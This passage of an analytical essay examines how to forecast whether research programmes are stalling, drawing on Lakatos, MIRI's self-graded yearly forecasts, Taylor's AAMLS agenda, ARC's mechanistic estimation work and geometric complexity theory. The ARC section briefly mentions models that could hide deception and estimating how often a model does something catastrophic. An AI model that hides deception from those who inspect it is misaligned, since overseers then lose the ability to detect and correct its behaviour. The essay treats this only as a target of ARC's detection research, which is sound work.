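Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game", he wrote, provided the players admit how badly they are doing. But in the same note he did tell people what to do, saying that journals should reject papers from degenerating programmes and foundations should refuse to fund those programmes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Feyerabend's objection as unanswered.

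It also describes a case where the test failed. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged that research explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with research explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that people were scoring much higher than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity could not explain that, and the environmental programme took the lead.

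Feyerabend's objection is strongest against final verdicts, which a forecaster does not have to give. A sign of stalling is useful if it is more common among stalled programmes than among live ones, even if some programmes recover after showing it. The time limit also stops being arbitrary when a funder must decide by the date a grant is due for renewal.

### Six signs and how they mislead

The first four signs in the table suggest that a programme is live, and the last two that it has stalled.

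| Sign | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Partial results | The methods still work on something | The solved case may be easy because it leaves out the hard part |
| A sharper statement of the obstacle | Researchers know what they need | They can restate an obstacle many times without getting past it |
| Counterexamples and impossibility proofs | Researchers can stop wasting time on approaches that cannot work | The approach that failed may have been the only promising one |
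| Tools that solve other people's problems | The methods have value outside the programme | The original problem may be no closer to a solution |
| A new goal after a failure | The old goal was probably out of reach | The new goal may be more precise or more ambitious |
| Researchers leaving | People with inside knowledge may have lost confidence | They may have left for unrelated reasons |

Suppose a forecaster thinks stalled programmes are twice as likely as live ones to lose a senior researcher in a given year. The invented programme with four results in eight years had a 47% chance of being live after three years without a result. Losing a senior researcher would halve the odds that it was live, lowering the chance to 31%. If the programme also changed its goal, and stalled programmes were twice as likely to do that too, the chance would fall to 18%.

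The second step assumes that the signs are independent. If the researcher left because the goal changed, the two signs are largely one piece of evidence, and the right figure is closer to 31%. Nobody has measured these ratios for research programmes, so a forecaster should be wary of giving any sign a ratio of ten.

### A tool from another problem

MIRI's work on Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself, looked stalled shortly before it made progress. Part of the difficulty comes from Löb's theorem. If a formal system could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove every statement, including false ones. An agent that reasons in a consistent system will therefore never find such a proof, and if it required one before building a successor that reasons the same way, it would never build the successor.

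According to MIRI, the last big step on the problem had come in late 2012. MIRI planned to give the problem lower priority in 2016 because it thought researchers needed other tools first, and it predicted "limited" progress. That year, logical induction solved several of the outstanding problems. A logical inductor works with probabilities instead of proofs, and it can place reasonable confidence in its own beliefs without running into paradox. MIRI rated the year's progress as "modest-to-strong".

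MIRI correctly judged that the problem needed another tool but misjudged how long the tool would take. MIRI's own small team developed it, and their work on logical uncertainty had already gone better than expected in 2015. A forecaster who hears that a programme is waiting for a tool should therefore find out whether anyone is building it.

The case also shows why forecasters should give even a stalled programme some chance of revival, because methods developed elsewhere may still solve the problem even if its own cannot. If the chance of this is 10% a year, the chance within two years is 19%. The yearly estimate should be higher when a neighbouring group is making progress on the missing tool, and lower when nobody can say what the tool would be.

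People remember rescues more easily than long waits that never ended, so this one case is weak evidence of how common rescues are. In 2016 MIRI also erred in the other direction, overestimating how ready some problems were. It had expected to put more effort into error tolerance and value specification that year, but made less progress on both than it had predicted.

### An agenda without clear targets

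In 2016, Jessica Taylor and colleagues drew up a new MIRI agenda called Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems (AAMLS). It focused on value specification and error tolerance, and listed eight theoretical problems about aligning systems much like existing ones. Taylor, who led the agenda, later explained in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* why so little had come of it.

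Taylor's main reason was that the problems were very hard, partly because of how the researchers had chosen them. They picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, whereas the more successful problems in agent foundations had come with a strong intuition that a solution must exist.

| Problem | Why it seemed solvable | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification: noticing when the training data leave an answer open | It seemed important, and a solution seemed plausible | Several forum posts, which Taylor later thought were probably a dead end |
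| Environmental goals: giving a system goals about the world and not only about its reward signal | Existing methods had flaws, and humans seem to do something different | No clear mathematical statement of the problem |
| Logical uncertainty (agent foundations) | A method that works in the long run seemed possible | Reflective oracles and logical induction |
| Vingean reflection (agent foundations) | Some kind of self-trust seemed possible | Model polymorphism and logical induction |

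On many of the other problems, Taylor and colleagues came to understand slightly more, but still only vaguely. Theory was also a poor fit for these problems, because nobody had a clear standard for what would count as a solution. Taylor came to think the difficulty was philosophical as well as mathematical, and found it hard to imagine even the premises or conclusions of a satisfying proof.

An outsider could have noticed this in 2016 by asking the researchers to write down the theorem they hoped to prove, even with some terms undefined. If researchers can't do this, the programme may need a new idea before it can produce its first partial result. This test is probably more useful than asking how strongly they believe a solution exists. Taylor compared researchers' intuitions after seeing which problems had progressed, and warned that a strong intuition can be wrong. Even a correct intuition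 may not help much in predicting when a solution will come. Researchers strongly believed that self-trust was possible, yet MIRI was ready to put Vingean reflection aside just before it made progress on the problem.

Another reason Taylor gave was that the agenda was "going for the throat", meaning that it tried to solve the whole alignment problem, including how to specify goals, and so met all the difficulties at once. Agent foundations did this less. This complicates any comparison between programmes, because one that works on easier parts of a problem will usually have more partial results to show, even if it is no closer to solving the whole problem.

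Taylor also spent much of the period on other work, including logical induction around September 2016 and, towards the end of the year, the disagreement between the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Taylor thought this was mostly the right choice but admitted that it made the official story somewhat misleading. That September, MIRI hired an assistant research fellow to support Taylor's work on the agenda, so an outsider would have seen the team growing just as its leader was turning to something else.

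A forecaster who knew that fewer hours of work had gone into the problems would discount the silence. But Taylor suspected that other work was more attractive partly because these problems were so difficult. When a leader drifts away, the silence becomes weaker evidence that the work has stalled, but the drift itself suggests that it has. It helps to ask researchers how they spent the past three months instead of what they officially work on.

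### Goals that change after criticism

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, lost confidence in the plan and then published detailed objections, with ARC's support. ARC hoped to build an explanation of a network's behaviour while the network trained. Matolcsi worried most about behaviour that has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so researchers have to take that pattern as given when they explain the model. But if they can take facts as given, they might also take it as given that the model behaves well when asked to, which is what ARC wants to explain.

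A related worry was that a search for good explanations might run out of computing power before it reached the parts of the model that could hide deception. For example, a model may encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both, and the search might use all its computing power rediscovering gravity.

Matolcsi also wrote that the team often put off its hardest questions until it had dealt with facts that have no internal explanation, and that it had made little progress on those. Outsiders could not have seen this. Meanwhile, the team studied tasks that avoid the issue, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. It is a warning sign when many postponed questions depend on the same unsolved problem, though working on an easier case first can be sensible.

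One ARC researcher agreed, after some thought, that every realistic application would involve facts of this kind, and that ARC should give them some attention alongside its other work. In 2026, a researcher who had just returned to ARC described how the plan had changed.

| Matolcsi's objection | ARC's earlier view | ARC's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some facts have no explanation inside the network | Some logical facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, might count as given | Everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation, and only facts about outside data count as given |
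| The search could waste its computing budget | The search must decide what is important to explain | One explanation, about as long as the network's weights, covers all the learned structure, and the estimator spends extra time on the rest |
| Behaviour can depend on tools such as the internet | The explanation should know as much as the model does | The method will learn simple facts about the outside world from data and derive the behaviour from them |

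When a research group changes its goal, it helps to ask whether the change makes failure easier or harder to recognise. ARC's change makes it easier, although a forecaster who knew only that the goal had changed would count the change as a bad sign. Under the earlier view, researchers who could not explain a chess program's play could have called the value of a queen a brute fact. They now have to predict how much less often the program wins after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than they could by playing out a set of games. The returning researcher said this made the agenda look much more ambitious and hoped ARC would now succeed or fail faster.

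The answer about outside data is weaker. ARC has given this part less attention and does not plan to focus on it until it can explain networks in purely computational settings, so the postponement that worried Matolcsi continues. Matolcsi also said that a method that explains several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks would be extremely impressive. ARC's theorem of May 2026 does not meet that standard because it covers networks with random weights.

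Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan would work at about 0%, while people at ARC usually said 10–20%. Neither figure is neutral. People who think a plan is hopeless tend to leave, so the remaining staff are more optimistic on average than the whole group of people who have studied it. Matolcsi said the stakes are so large that any higher figure would have been a reason to keep working at ARC, and admitted never fully understanding the views of Christiano and Mark Xu. Matolcsi's objections are more useful than either number because anyone can check later whether ARC has met them.

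### A programme that expects to outlive its founder

Geometric complexity theory, a much older programme, shows how the same signs look over 25 years. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed it in 2001 to attack problems related to P versus NP using algebraic geometry and the mathematics of symmetry. In *How to prove NP different from P*, Fortnow (2008) reports that Mulmuley predicted over lunch that the programme would eventually lead to a proof that P and NP differ, but not in Mulmuley's lifetime. Fortnow compared the programme to studying hard for a month to make climbing tools that are not yet good enough for the mountain.

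A lack of success so far is almost useless for testing a forecast like this. Suppose a programme that is still progressing would need 100 years on average to reach its goal. A stalled programme is then only 1.3 times as likely as a progressing one to go 25 years without success, so nearly all the evidence has to come from other signs.

The programme's first target is a simpler relative of P versus NP. The determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers both combine products that take one entry from each row and each column. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate large determinants quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to calculate large permanents. Mathematicians can rewrite the permanent of an m × m table as the determinant of a larger n × n table. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the smallest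 possible n grows faster than any fixed power of m. *No Occurrence Obstructions in Geometric Complexity Theory* (Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Panova, 2016) reports that n = 2^m − 1 is always enough, while the best proven lower bounds on n grow only like m².

Mulmuley and Sohoni wanted to use symmetries to prove that n must be large for an n × n determinant to express the permanent. Their method builds one family of polynomials from the determinant and another from the permanent, and breaks the functions on each family into basic types. If the n × n determinant could express the permanent, every type would appear at least as often for the determinant as for the permanent. A type that appears more often for the permanent, called a *multiplicity obstruction*, would therefore prove that n is too small. Mulmuley and Sohoni conjectured that researchers would need only a simpler kind, an *occurrence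 obstruction*, which is a type that appears for the permanent but never for the determinant.

The programme produced its first significant bounds in 2012. Bürgisser and Ikenmeyer (2012), in *Explicit Lower Bounds via Geometric Complexity Theory*, used occurrence obstructions to show that multiplying two m × m matrices has a border rank, a measure of computational difficulty, of at least 1.5m² − 2. Another method had recently given a stronger bound. Still, a forecaster would have seen a partial result and a tool that worked on another important problem, both from the approach that most of the programme's researchers were pursuing.

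Four years later, Bürgisser and colleagues proved that the approach cannot work for the main problem. Once n is at least m²⁵, every type that appears for the permanent also appears for the determinant. Occurrence obstructions therefore cannot show that n must exceed m²⁵, but proving Valiant's conjecture requires showing that n must grow faster than every power of m. Several earlier papers had provided warnings by ruling out particular ways of finding these obstructions. The 2012 success did not reveal the problem because it concerned a different question.

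Suppose a forecaster in 2015 had given the programme a 10% chance of eventually proving Valiant's conjecture: 6% through occurrence obstructions and 4% only through the more general multiplicity obstructions. The proof that occurrence obstructions can't work would have lowered the total to 4 out of the remaining 94, or a little over 4%.

The proof also made the obstacle clearer. To compare a small permanent with a large determinant, researchers first multiply the permanent by a power of another expression, a step called padding. The proof uses the padding and almost nothing specific to the permanent, so it works equally well for any other polynomial of the same degree and number of variables. Ikenmeyer, Panova and another colleague found that occurrence obstructions also fail when the problem is restated without padding, which had been the obvious repair. A successful method will have to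 use more information than whether a type appears.

The programme's own researchers ruled out the route, in work that grew out of a 2014 research gathering in Berkeley that Mulmuley helped organise. Researchers who were only patching the programme would have had little reason to look for a proof that its main conjecture was false.

Work has continued on the remaining route, multiplicity obstructions, which *Plethysm is in #BQP* (2026) describes as one current approach to the permanent problem. *Geometric Complexity Theory and Graph Isomorphism* (2026) applies them to telling networks of points and lines apart. It finds infinitely many pairs that multiplicity obstructions can distinguish but occurrence obstructions cannot, so multiplicity obstructions are stronger, at least in this setting. It also proves that obstructions of any fixed degree, a measure of their complexity, can separate only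 a limited number of networks. Whether obstructions of unlimited degree do better is still open.

*Recent Advances in Debordering Methods* (2025) lists links between the programme and several other fields, including optimisation, but reports that existing tools have not settled Valiant's conjectures. Backing the programme in 2008 to get new mathematics would have been right, but a funder who wanted a proof that P and NP differ would still be waiting, as Mulmuley had said they would be.

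## Checking a research institute's predictions against its results

Mulmuley's forecast covers more than a lifetime, so nobody can check it yet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made forecasts that could be checked within a year, and it published grades for its own work alongside them. This is the best-documented forecasting record in alignment theory, though MIRI both made the forecasts and judged the results.

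### Forecasts one year ahead

MIRI forecast its progress in five areas on a scale where 1 meant "limited" progress, 3 meant "modest" and 5 meant "sizable". The figures for 2015 and 2016 come from MIRI's review of 2016, and those for 2017 come from its research plan for 2018.

| Area | 2015: forecast, grade | 2016: forecast, grade | 2017: forecast, grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
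| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection (trusting a smarter successor) | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Error tolerance (accepting correction) | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Value specification (stating what people want) | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

In 2015 and 2016, five of the ten grades matched MIRI's forecasts, two were higher and three were lower. The forecasts and the grades both averaged 2.8, so MIRI's mistakes were about which areas would advance, not how much progress to expect overall.

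The numbers are less precise than they look. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) explains that each one reflects the largest result in an area, so ten modest results in a year still count as "modest". A forecast also combines the chance of a result with its size. Someone certain of weak-to-modest progress would forecast a 2, but so might someone who sees a 25% chance of sizable progress and a 75% chance of almost none, because the average is the same. A funder hoping for a breakthrough would want to know the separate probabilities as well as the average.

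The forecasts were partly plans. Soares, who made them until 2018, considered how many hours researchers would spend on each area. The 2016 forecast for Vingean reflection was low because MIRI had decided to work on it less. Some of the errors therefore arose because researchers spent their time differently than expected. In the second half of 2016, for example, MIRI's researchers did less research than planned, partly because they were writing up new results and research proposals.

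### Comparison with simple rules

A forecaster who knew nothing about MIRI could have predicted "modest" every time. For 2015 and 2016, this rule matches three of the ten grades, and its average error is 1.2 points, compared with 1.0 for MIRI's predictions. The average squared error, which gives large errors more weight, is 2.2 for both.

Luck could explain much of MIRI's better score. If someone had assigned MIRI's ten forecasts to the ten outcomes at random, at least five would have matched about 9% of the time. The 2016 forecast for logical uncertainty is also in doubt, because MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists it as 3 and three other MIRI pages list it as 5. If 3 is right, MIRI had four matches and an average error of 1.2, the same as always predicting "modest".

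Another simple rule is to predict that each area will get the same grade as the year before. This rule requires a previous grade, so the comparison covers 2016 and 2017.

| Method | Exact matches out of ten | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's forecasts | 5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Always "modest" | 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Same grade as last year | 5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Assuming each year's grade would match the previous year's would have been more accurate than MIRI's predictions, because MIRI made the same mistakes twice. It expected modest progress on error tolerance in 2016 after making almost none in 2015. It expected almost no progress on Vingean reflection in 2017 after unexpectedly good progress in 2016.

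Bourgon wrote in July 2016 that the failure on error tolerance might mean the problem was harder than MIRI had thought. But he was more optimistic about it than before, because of advances in logical uncertainty and promising discussions with other researchers. Those reasons were specific and sensible, but the area scored 1 again. Ten forecasts can't prove that past scores are a better guide than such reasoning, especially since it is easy to choose the rule of relying on them in hindsight. They do give forecasters reason to ask why next year should differ from the last.

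### Weaknesses of a self-graded record

Only the 2017 forecasts have an exact date. Soares recorded them on 21 March, and they covered the rest of that year. The expectations for 2015 appear alongside their grades in Bourgon's July 2016 review, so readers have to trust that MIRI set the expectations beforehand.

Outsiders also have to trust the grades MIRI gives its own work. MIRI gave its 2017 work on trustworthy successors a 4, citing "significant progress on the tiling problem". This is apparently the work that Soares promised to publish in 2018, but MIRI's next two annual updates did not list it. An outsider could not have checked whether it deserved a 4 or a 2.

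Changing the categories can improve a score too. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant reorganised the research areas, merging most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification into one category, "robust delegation". For 2016, this replaced errors of three, two and one points in the old areas with a single error of one point. MIRI itself warned readers that the new table made its predictions look more accurate than they were. Garrabrant expected modest progress in 2018 on the new category "embedded world-models", the successor to logical uncertainty. MIRI graded that progress as limited in *2018 in review* (2019).

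MIRI's predictions were more accurate for things it controlled. At the end of 2017 it planned to hire about ten research staff in two years, and by December 2019 it had added eight, with a ninth starting two months later. Its spending forecasts were fairly close, but its ranges were too narrow.

| Year | Forecast range | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million | Just under $2.1 million |
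| 2019 | $4.4–5.5 million | About $6 million |
| 2020 | $6.4–7.4 million | Slightly above $7.4 million |

All three figures fell outside the range, two of them narrowly. An institute that is overconfident about its own budget is probably more overconfident about proving theorems, where it has much less control over the outcome and nobody whose job is to report it.

### A hope for the next five years

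In June 2015 Soares (2015), MIRI's new executive director, answered questions from the public online. He recalled one of his answers at a similar session that MIRI (2016) held in October 2016. He had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years:

- reasoning well, in the long run, about mathematics that nobody has yet proved or refuted
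- identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a goal
- learning about an environment from inside it
- working out what a system's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world
- reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners

The hope came true within 16 months. Garrabrant developed logical induction, which Soares counted as serious progress on two of the problems, and maybe three.

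It is hard to say how surprising this was, because Soares said "thrilled" instead of giving a probability. If he meant that the chance was about even, and the hazard rate was constant, a success within 16 months had a 17% chance. That would make his estimate look somewhat pessimistic, but events with a 17% chance are common. Soares was also judging his own institute's work, during what MIRI called its most ambitious funding drive to date. Still, others later agreed that logical induction was important, though they did not say the same of most of MIRI's results.

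The success was little help in predicting later results. At a rate of one result every 16 months, two or three more would have followed by the end of 2019. The main list for agent foundations has one, functional decision theory, although by then MIRI was keeping most of its research private.

### The directions begun in 2017

By then, MIRI's leaders had put their main hopes in other research. By early 2017 they had raised their estimate of the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would arrive before 2035. They started several new lines of research, which they described as very preliminary, and planned to keep them private until at least late that year. They planned to decide in the autumn how much more effort to put into them.

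Soares wanted practical foundations for AI that people could align and that did not depend on gradient descent, the procedure by which today's AI systems learn. Gradient descent adjusts millions or billions of numbers a little at a time until the system performs well. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, so it is hard to understand. Soares's project involved much more programming than agent foundations did. MIRI also expected it to be easier to recruit for, because the work seemed to "give out its own guideposts" and so new staff would need less of a rare kind of judgement.

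In December 2019, MIRI published a progress report as part of an appeal for $1 million. Soares wrote that the year had been slower than expected, but that he had a sense of "steady progress" and felt less confused each week. For example, researchers would discover that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He had expected exciting results sooner and was disappointed by how long the work had taken, but he still expected such results "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

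A year later, MIRI announced that the project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, was hopeful enough about it to keep it as his main focus. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to different experiments.

The 2019 forecast fails the clairvoyant test because it did not define an exciting result or give a date, so nobody can score it, even though it clearly turned out badly. Feeling less confused was evidence of something, but researchers can become steadily less confused about a problem while learning that their approach won't solve it.

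### Three explanations and a deadline

Soares could not tell why the project had failed. He gave three possible reasons, each with different consequences for anyone thinking of trying again.

| Possible reason | What it would mean for a second attempt |
|---|---|
| MIRI carried out the work badly | A better team could succeed with the same theory |
| The subject is inherently difficult | The same approach might work, but slowly |
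| The underlying theory is flawed | More time and better people would not help |

The second reason describes a slow programme and the third a stalled one. Soares could not say which it was, even though he had led the work for more than three years and had seen everything outsiders could not, so access to private research evidently doesn't settle the question.

MIRI stopped anyway, because its leaders wanted alignable foundations to be ready before anyone built the first AGI. Soares argued that if work was going slowly enough, it was better to give up and try something with a real chance of being finished in time. He and others still had some hope in the theory, but trying to rescue it would have taken time away from looking for a better plan.

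An invented example shows how a deadline can reverse the decision. Suppose the old project will eventually succeed but needs another 20 years on average. A new project has a 50% chance of being workable and, if it is, would take five years on average. With constant hazard rates, the chances of success are as follows.

| Time available | Old project | New project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 39% | 43% |
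| 30 years | 78% | 50% |

The old project is much the better choice if AGI is 30 years away, but the new one is slightly better if AGI is ten years away, even though the new project may be impossible. So outsiders should not conclude that a line of research was hopeless just because MIRI abandoned it. The decision depends as much on when MIRI expects AGI to arrive as on the research's chance of success.

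The argument also requires a better alternative, and MIRI did not have one. It was no more hopeful about other groups' proposals than before, and said it was regrouping and searching for plans.

### From research to policy

The search continued through 2021 and 2022, with some support still going to agent foundations and the projects begun in 2017. In 2024 Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, announced the outcome: MIRI would still do research, but would probably prioritize policy and communications. Its main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans.

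This was partly a forecast about alignment research as a whole. Bourgon wrote that the field was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that it had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". He also gave reasons unrelated to theorems. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers gave dates for AGI, with a median of nine years away, though one expected it to take 52 years.

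At least one person at MIRI disagreed, arguing in a note in the announcement that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The dissenter suggested using MIRI's experience with agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards and regulation.

The agent foundations team has apparently left MIRI, so no one has continued the institute's technical forecasts. To estimate how fast agent foundations is moving today, a forecaster has to look at individual researchers and smaller groups, none of which has published a comparable table.

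### What outside reviewers thought in 2016

Open Philanthropy, an outside funder, reviewed the same work in 2016, when MIRI was still making yearly forecasts. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. It favoured work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request, because the funder wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

The four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The eight outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, and MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer. The advisers and staff then spent a day discussing what they had read.

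The advisers concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the funder might support. They compared the five results to one to three years' work by an unsupervised graduate student, and added that a supervised student would have done substantially more in that time.

The funder decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, partly to recognise MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem and to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. The funder also thought its own judgement might be wrong. Few people were qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longest, tended to be the most favourable.

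MIRI had argued beforehand that the reviews would be weak evidence about its progress, because reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the work was good. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) includes comments Yudkowsky wrote before the review. He expected the most useful ideas to be so simple that reviewers would think they could have had them too, and he considered a difficult-looking proof a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around".

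Yudkowsky's argument makes MIRI's work very hard to criticise. It implies that reviewers who find a result easy have missed its point, and that reviewers who find it hard have seen only MIRI's confusion. He may still be right about which ideas matter, and many important definitions do look obvious afterwards.

### Scoring the predictions made before the review

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for the funder, asked MIRI to predict the reviews before anyone had written them. Soares replied with probabilities that reviewers would find each paper "bad", "meh" or "good", adding that he had not thought very hard about them.

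Open Philanthropy published five outside reviews of three papers. "Inductive Coherence" was about giving mathematical claims probabilities that are consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of two claims that can't both be true never add up to more than 100%. "Asymptotic Convergence" was about learning from patterns, such as noticing that 3 and 5 are equally common among the digits of π. The third paper was about proof-checking software that reasons about itself. The reviewers did not use Soares's labels, so the last column is an interpretation.

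| Paper | Soares's forecast: bad, meh, good | What the outside reviewers thought | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20%, 60%, 20% | Clearly written, but the model is of little use | Meh or bad |
| | | "Not extremely impressed" | Meh |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 35%, 57%, 8% | Problems in the proofs and only vague relevance | Bad |
| | | A competent student could derive it in a day or two | Bad |
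| Proof-checking software | 25%, 65%, 10% | An important step that few people could take | Good |

Soares expected about three lukewarm reviews out of five. The actual reviews were more divided, with two or three bad and one very good.

Squared error also works for three labels. The correct label counts as 1 and the others as 0, and the score is the sum of the squared gaps between these values and the forecast probabilities. For the proof-checking paper, this gives 0.25² + 0.65² + 0.9², or 1.30. Lower is better, and someone who gave each label a one-third chance would score 0.67 every time. Soares's average over the five reviews is 0.66 if the first one counts as "meh" and 0.82 if it counts as "bad". He therefore did about as well as that or worse, though five reviews are too few to say much about his skill.

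He did better at predicting the advisers' views on whether the papers would reduce AI risk. He thought "bad" was the most likely verdict, giving it probabilities of 45% and 55%. Of the four published reviews by advisers, one described the work as fairly typical and the other three placed it at or near "less promising than usual". His average score is between 0.52 and 0.62, depending on how one labels the borderline cases.

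Soares also made more specific predictions, and he was better at predicting how outsiders would react to MIRI's choice of problems than what they would find in its mathematics. He expected reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" to complain that it ignored standard simplifications, and two of them did. He said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. One reviewer found several gaps in the proofs and could not confirm the main theorem, but suspected that the gaps could be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

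### Who judged the pace better

MIRI's researchers were better than the reviewers at seeing what would come next. They thought the conflict between the two papers on logical uncertainty was the most interesting thing about them. The simple methods for respecting logic and for learning from patterns did not seem to work together, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. In *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum comments, Soares lists this conflict first among the results MIRI originally sent to the funder. The reviewers mostly judged each paper by itself. One adviser noticed the conflict and could imagine it leading somewhere, but was not very optimistic.

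An outsider who relied on the reviews would have expected little from this line of work just before it produced MIRI's best-known result. But MIRI's advantage came mainly from having more information. It already had logical induction when the funder was reviewing the earlier papers, so it did not need to be better at forecasting.

So far, the outside advisers' view of whether the agenda would matter has held up better than MIRI's. In 2016, the advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the use of large neural networks trained on data. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems use deep learning, and MIRI has moved its main effort away from the agenda twice. Agent foundations has also produced results less often since 2017. This doesn't prove that the theory is useless, because researchers may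 still find a way to apply it.

Open Philanthropy soon changed its view. In October 2017 it raised its support to $1.25 million a year for three years, close to the yearly amount it had decided against in 2016. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) reports that the funder now aimed to cover about half of the institute's budget. Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million in February 2019 and made its largest grant to MIRI, $7.7 million, in April 2020, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020). A committee set the 2020 amount by combining its members' judgements, and the funder saw much the same advantages and drawbacks as before.

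Eight months after that grant, MIRI's leaders gave up on the research they had been most excited about. Neither the outsiders, who could see very little of the work, nor the insiders, who saw all of it and had expected good results soon, had predicted this. MIRI's yearly forecasts put numbers on its progress in decision theory and value specification, but they left out this project because they excluded any research that the institute did not expect to make public in the near future.

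## Setting milestones, deadlines and stopping points

MIRI's leaders gave up their main project in 2020 without having published what would make them stop. If researchers don't commit to stopping conditions in advance, they can easily keep extending a struggling project year after year. A useful commitment includes an event that outsiders can check, a date, a probability, and a decision that depends on the outcome. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published some of these elements for its current work, but not all four for any one event.

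### ARC's narrower goal

Before 2025, ARC wanted mechanistic estimates of mathematical quantities but had no benchmark for when an estimate was good enough. It then chose random sampling. A sampler that runs a network on N random inputs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. Under the matching sampling principle, a mechanistic estimator with a short explanation of the network should do no worse.

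Neyman and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough analysis suggests that it outputs 1 50% of the time, but the true figure is 49%. A sampler would need about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the explanation shows that only the first 10 bits affect the output, the estimator needs to check only 1,024 cases.

| Runs allowed | Typical error of sampling | Typical error of the mechanistic estimator |
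|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.2 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |
| 1,024 | 1.6 percentage points | None |
| 10,000 | 0.5 percentage points | None |

With 512 runs, the estimator checks half the cases and uses 50% as the average for the rest. The 49% is an accident of this circuit and isn't in the explanation, so the estimator can only find it by checking cases. Some computations have so little structure that a mechanistic estimator can only match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

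Eric Neyman of ARC attributes most of the team's unusually fast progress in 2025 to its new goal. Researchers could now test a method by experiment or proof, and the test was relevant to estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. The goal also gave them smaller questions to work on, such as how to beat sampling on one type of network.

The theorem of May 2026 supports this account. It relies on cumulant propagation, a method ARC published in 2022. Hilton writes that the researchers found the details that make the method accurate enough only because they were trying to beat sampling. This is the team's own judgement, and nobody can know what it would have found under the old goal. The new goal also came with easier test cases. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes how the team moved from language models to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

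### What ARC has put on record

ARC's statements about its future differ in how easily anyone can score them.

| Date | Statement | What a judge could check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | ARC hopes to have results on three subjects ready "in the coming months" | Whether they appear | Results on two appeared in May 2026 |
| January 2026 | Matching sampling on a certain 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough | The method's error and computing cost | No confirmed solution |
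| June 2026 | Continued failure on toy examples would be a red flag | Very little, without a list of examples or a date | Open |
| 2026 | ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its labour obsolete | Three capabilities, but with no calendar date | Open |
| 2026 | If ARC fails, there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months | Whether ARC announces a failure | The 12 months end in 2027 |

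The first of these went fairly well. Six months after Neyman's November post, ARC published its theorem on random networks and its methods for random products. However, the post had counted the permanent of a random matrix as solved, and the published methods did worse than sampling on it. ARC has apparently not yet published a result on the third subject, a network with one very wide hidden layer and a trained final layer.

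Paul Christiano's 10% forecast is harder to score because its deadline is the arrival of AI that makes ARC's researchers obsolete, and people may disagree about when that has happened. A panel could judge whether ARC had met each of the most ambitious goals, which are defined in a footnote to *Returning to ARC*. They are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so even for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't.

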